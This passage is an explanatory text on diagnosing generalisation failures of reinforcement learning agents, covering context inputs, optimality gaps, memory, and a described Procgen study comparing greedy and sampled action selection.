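Comparing an agent that sees the true context with one that does not can miss a real information problem, because explicit context does not always help in practice. In *Contextualize Me*, showing the context helped a simulated walker when the viscosity of its surroundings varied, but made no meaningful difference to average return on a pendulum of varying length. When gravity and pole length both varied in CartPole, the agent that could not see the context did much better. As with Ndir and colleagues' Ant agents, the informed agent's lower score reflects a problem in training, not the value of the information.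 One check is to give the informed agent a false context at test time. If its actions do not change, it has not learned to use the context.

The informed agent also needs to train on several contexts. In a simple task used by Chapman and colleagues, an agent's position shifts by its action plus a context vector $c$, and the reward is highest for moving in the direction of $c$. All the agents could read $c$, but those trained with a single value did much worse at other values than those trained on a range around it, because an agent cannot learn how $c$ affects the task if $c$ never changes in training.

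Another option is to compare one general agent with specialists that each train on a single context. *Contextualize Me* calls the average difference from the best possible return the optimality gap,

$$\mathcal{OG} = \mathbb{E}_{c}\big[G_{c,\pi^*} - G_{c,\pi}\big],$$

where $G_{c,\pi}$ is the return of policy $\pi$ in context $c$, and uses specialists to approximate the optimal policy $\pi^*$. On CartPole with 64 pole lengths, the general agent scored at least 30 points less than the specialists and completed about 40% fewer episodes. This looks like the cost of not knowing the length. But the right way to balance the pole hardly depends on its length, so much of the gap probably comes from the difficulty of learning 64 versions of the task at once.

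**More training contexts.** An early gain does not distinguish the two problems, because more levels leave a game agent fewer accidental patterns to rely on, and more floors give a robot better practice at adapting. The score at which the gains stop is more informative. On the floor with unknown grip, no number of training floors can raise the average above 5.4. A limited network can also cause a plateau, as the shallow network did on CoinRun, so the experimenter should compare the plateau with that of an informed agent that uses the same network.

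The generalisation gap can mislead here because it shrinks if extra contexts make the training set harder and lower the training score. Test return avoids this problem. The new contexts should come from the same range as the old ones. Otherwise, test values that used to require extrapolation may fall inside the training range, which makes the test easier for a different reason.

If an agent performs better with memory, this suggests that earlier observations in the episode contain useful information missing from the current one. That information may be unrelated to the context. For example, a single image does not show how fast a character is moving unless the designer adds that information, so memory can help even on one fixed level. The experimenter can rule out this explanation by including velocity in the observations of both agents, with and without memory.

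Plotting reward by time step also helps. On a slippery floor, a robot that tests the grip earns −1 on the first step and 0.2 on each later one. A robot that had learned a better fixed way of walking would not show this pattern.

Memory may not help even when information is missing. The agent may have had no safe way to gather evidence, or training may have given it no reason to use its memory, as with Rahme's level encoder on Procgen. If memory does help, the agent may be uncertain about what it sees rather than about the physics. Changing appearance and physics separately can distinguish these two kinds of uncertainty.

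The experimenter first changes the artwork or lighting with the physics fixed, then changes the physics with the rendering fixed. The second test is harder to interpret. Heavier limbs may make the task harder for any policy, so the experimenter should also train another agent only on the new physics to see what score is possible. As in Lu and colleagues' experiments, some of the drop in score can also come from unfamiliar positions and speeds, even if the agent has the correct value for the new mass.

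The two changes can also interact. Suppose a robot scores 6 in its training conditions, 5 with new scenery, 4 with new friction and 1 with both. The separate losses add up to 3, but the combined loss is 5. The robot might lose the other 2 points because it normally watches its foot to judge how far it slips, and the new scenery makes the foot hard to see. In that case, it needs better features to resolve its uncertainty about the friction.

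### Choosing actions and measuring chance on Procgen

All these comparisons assume that the score measures the policy the experimenter trained. A September 2026 study by Keshari, an independent researcher, shows that on Procgen, whether it does depends on how the agent chooses actions during the test. A trained network gives each action a probability, and the agent can either sample from these probabilities, as in training, or act greedily by always taking the most likely action.

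Keshari trained PPO agents on 200 levels in each of eight games for 8 million steps, a third of the usual amount. He trained six agents per game, with three runs for each of two network designs. He then tested the same final networks under both rules, on the training levels and on 100 new ones. Each agent played 384 episodes for each rule and set of levels. An agent pressing buttons at random played the same selections of levels to provide a chance baseline for every score. The table gives average returns in four of the games.

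| Game | Levels | Random play | Sampled | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | Training | 1.24 | 7.48 | 1.21 |
| Miner | New | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Heist | Training | 3.54 | 4.42 | 1.16 |
| Heist | New | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |
| CoinRun | Training | 2.94 | 5.74 | 3.76 |
| CoinRun | New | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| FruitBot | Training | −2.43 | 24.10 | 26.68 |
| FruitBot | New | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |

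On new Miner levels, the sampled policy scored five times as much as random play, while the greedy policy scored below random play in all six runs. In FruitBot, however, greedy play did better. The choice between sampling and greedy play also changes the generalisation gap, which in Miner is 1.55 with sampling and 0.61 with greedy play, so the much weaker greedy policy appears to generalise better.

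In Heist, the sampled policy's score on new levels was indistinguishable from chance, so its gap of 1.54 is little help in judging what carries over to them. Longer runs of 25 million steps, which also used more parallel copies of the game, raised its training score to 6.94 but left its score on new levels at 3.00. An experimenter who looked only at the larger gap might conclude that generalisation had got worse, although the shorter runs had shown no measurable generalisation.

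Keshari also examined the released code of twelve earlier Procgen projects. The eleven that test on new levels all sample actions for agents like PPO. In nine of them, the evaluation code inherits this behaviour without making an explicit choice. Six, including the code for IBAC-SNI and the original Procgen paper, report a running average of test episodes collected during training, which mixes several versions of the policy. They measure training scores the same way, so the comparison between training and test scores is consistent. Keshari audited only the code, not published results, and does not claim that any published number is wrong.

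He recommends testing a fixed network, stating the rule for choosing actions, fixing the random selection of levels and reporting the score of random play on both sets. But an agent that always presses the same button, or one trained without seeing the screen, can beat random play without having learned anything about the levels.

### Whether uncertainty explains the Miner result

Randomised policies can be optimal for a memoryless agent that is unsure how to read a new level. The Miner scores could reflect such implicit uncertainty, but they don't establish it. Keshari suggests a related mechanism, in which two actions have nearly equal probability and greedy play always picks the slightly more probable one. The agent may then repeat a failing route that random choices would eventually leave. He calls this plausible but does not isolate its effect.

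Keshari tested one alternative explanation. Several of Procgen's 15 actions have the same effect, and in Miner three of them move the character left. If the network divides the probability of moving left among these three, another action can have the highest probability even though moving left is more likely overall. Keshari therefore added up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing the most likely. The score on new Miner levels did not improve (it was 0.47), which makes this explanation less likely. The check is imprecise, because it also lowered scores in StarPilot, where it should have made little difference. Some of the actions it grouped may not have been equivalent.

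The scores on the training levels are stronger evidence against a simple link to generalisation. Greedy play scored 1.21 there, about the same as random play, while sampling scored 7.48. Most of the difference between the two rules therefore appeared on levels the agents had already practised, so the unfamiliarity of new levels can't explain it.

Incomplete learning can produce this result without any hidden information. Suppose the exit is to the right, and the agent moves right with probability 0.55 in one cell but left with probability 0.55 in the next. If it always takes the more probable action, it moves back and forth between the two cells forever, but if it samples its actions, it soon gets past them. With more training, it might learn to go right in both. Limited training leaves the agent unsure even about levels it has visited, so one could still call this uncertainty, but uncertainty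 of this kind does not explain why new levels are harder.

Unfamiliar levels may still make the problem worse. Greedy play lost half its Miner score on new levels, while sampled play lost only about a fifth. In the longer Heist runs, greedy play matched random play on the training levels (3.55 against 3.54) but scored far below it on new ones (0.92 against 3.15). This pattern is closer to what implicit uncertainty would produce, although sampling only brought the agent back to about chance.

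A clearer test would use agents that have mastered the training levels when playing greedily. If sampling then helped only on new levels, and helped most where independently trained policies disagreed, implicit uncertainty would explain the benefit much better than incomplete learning would.
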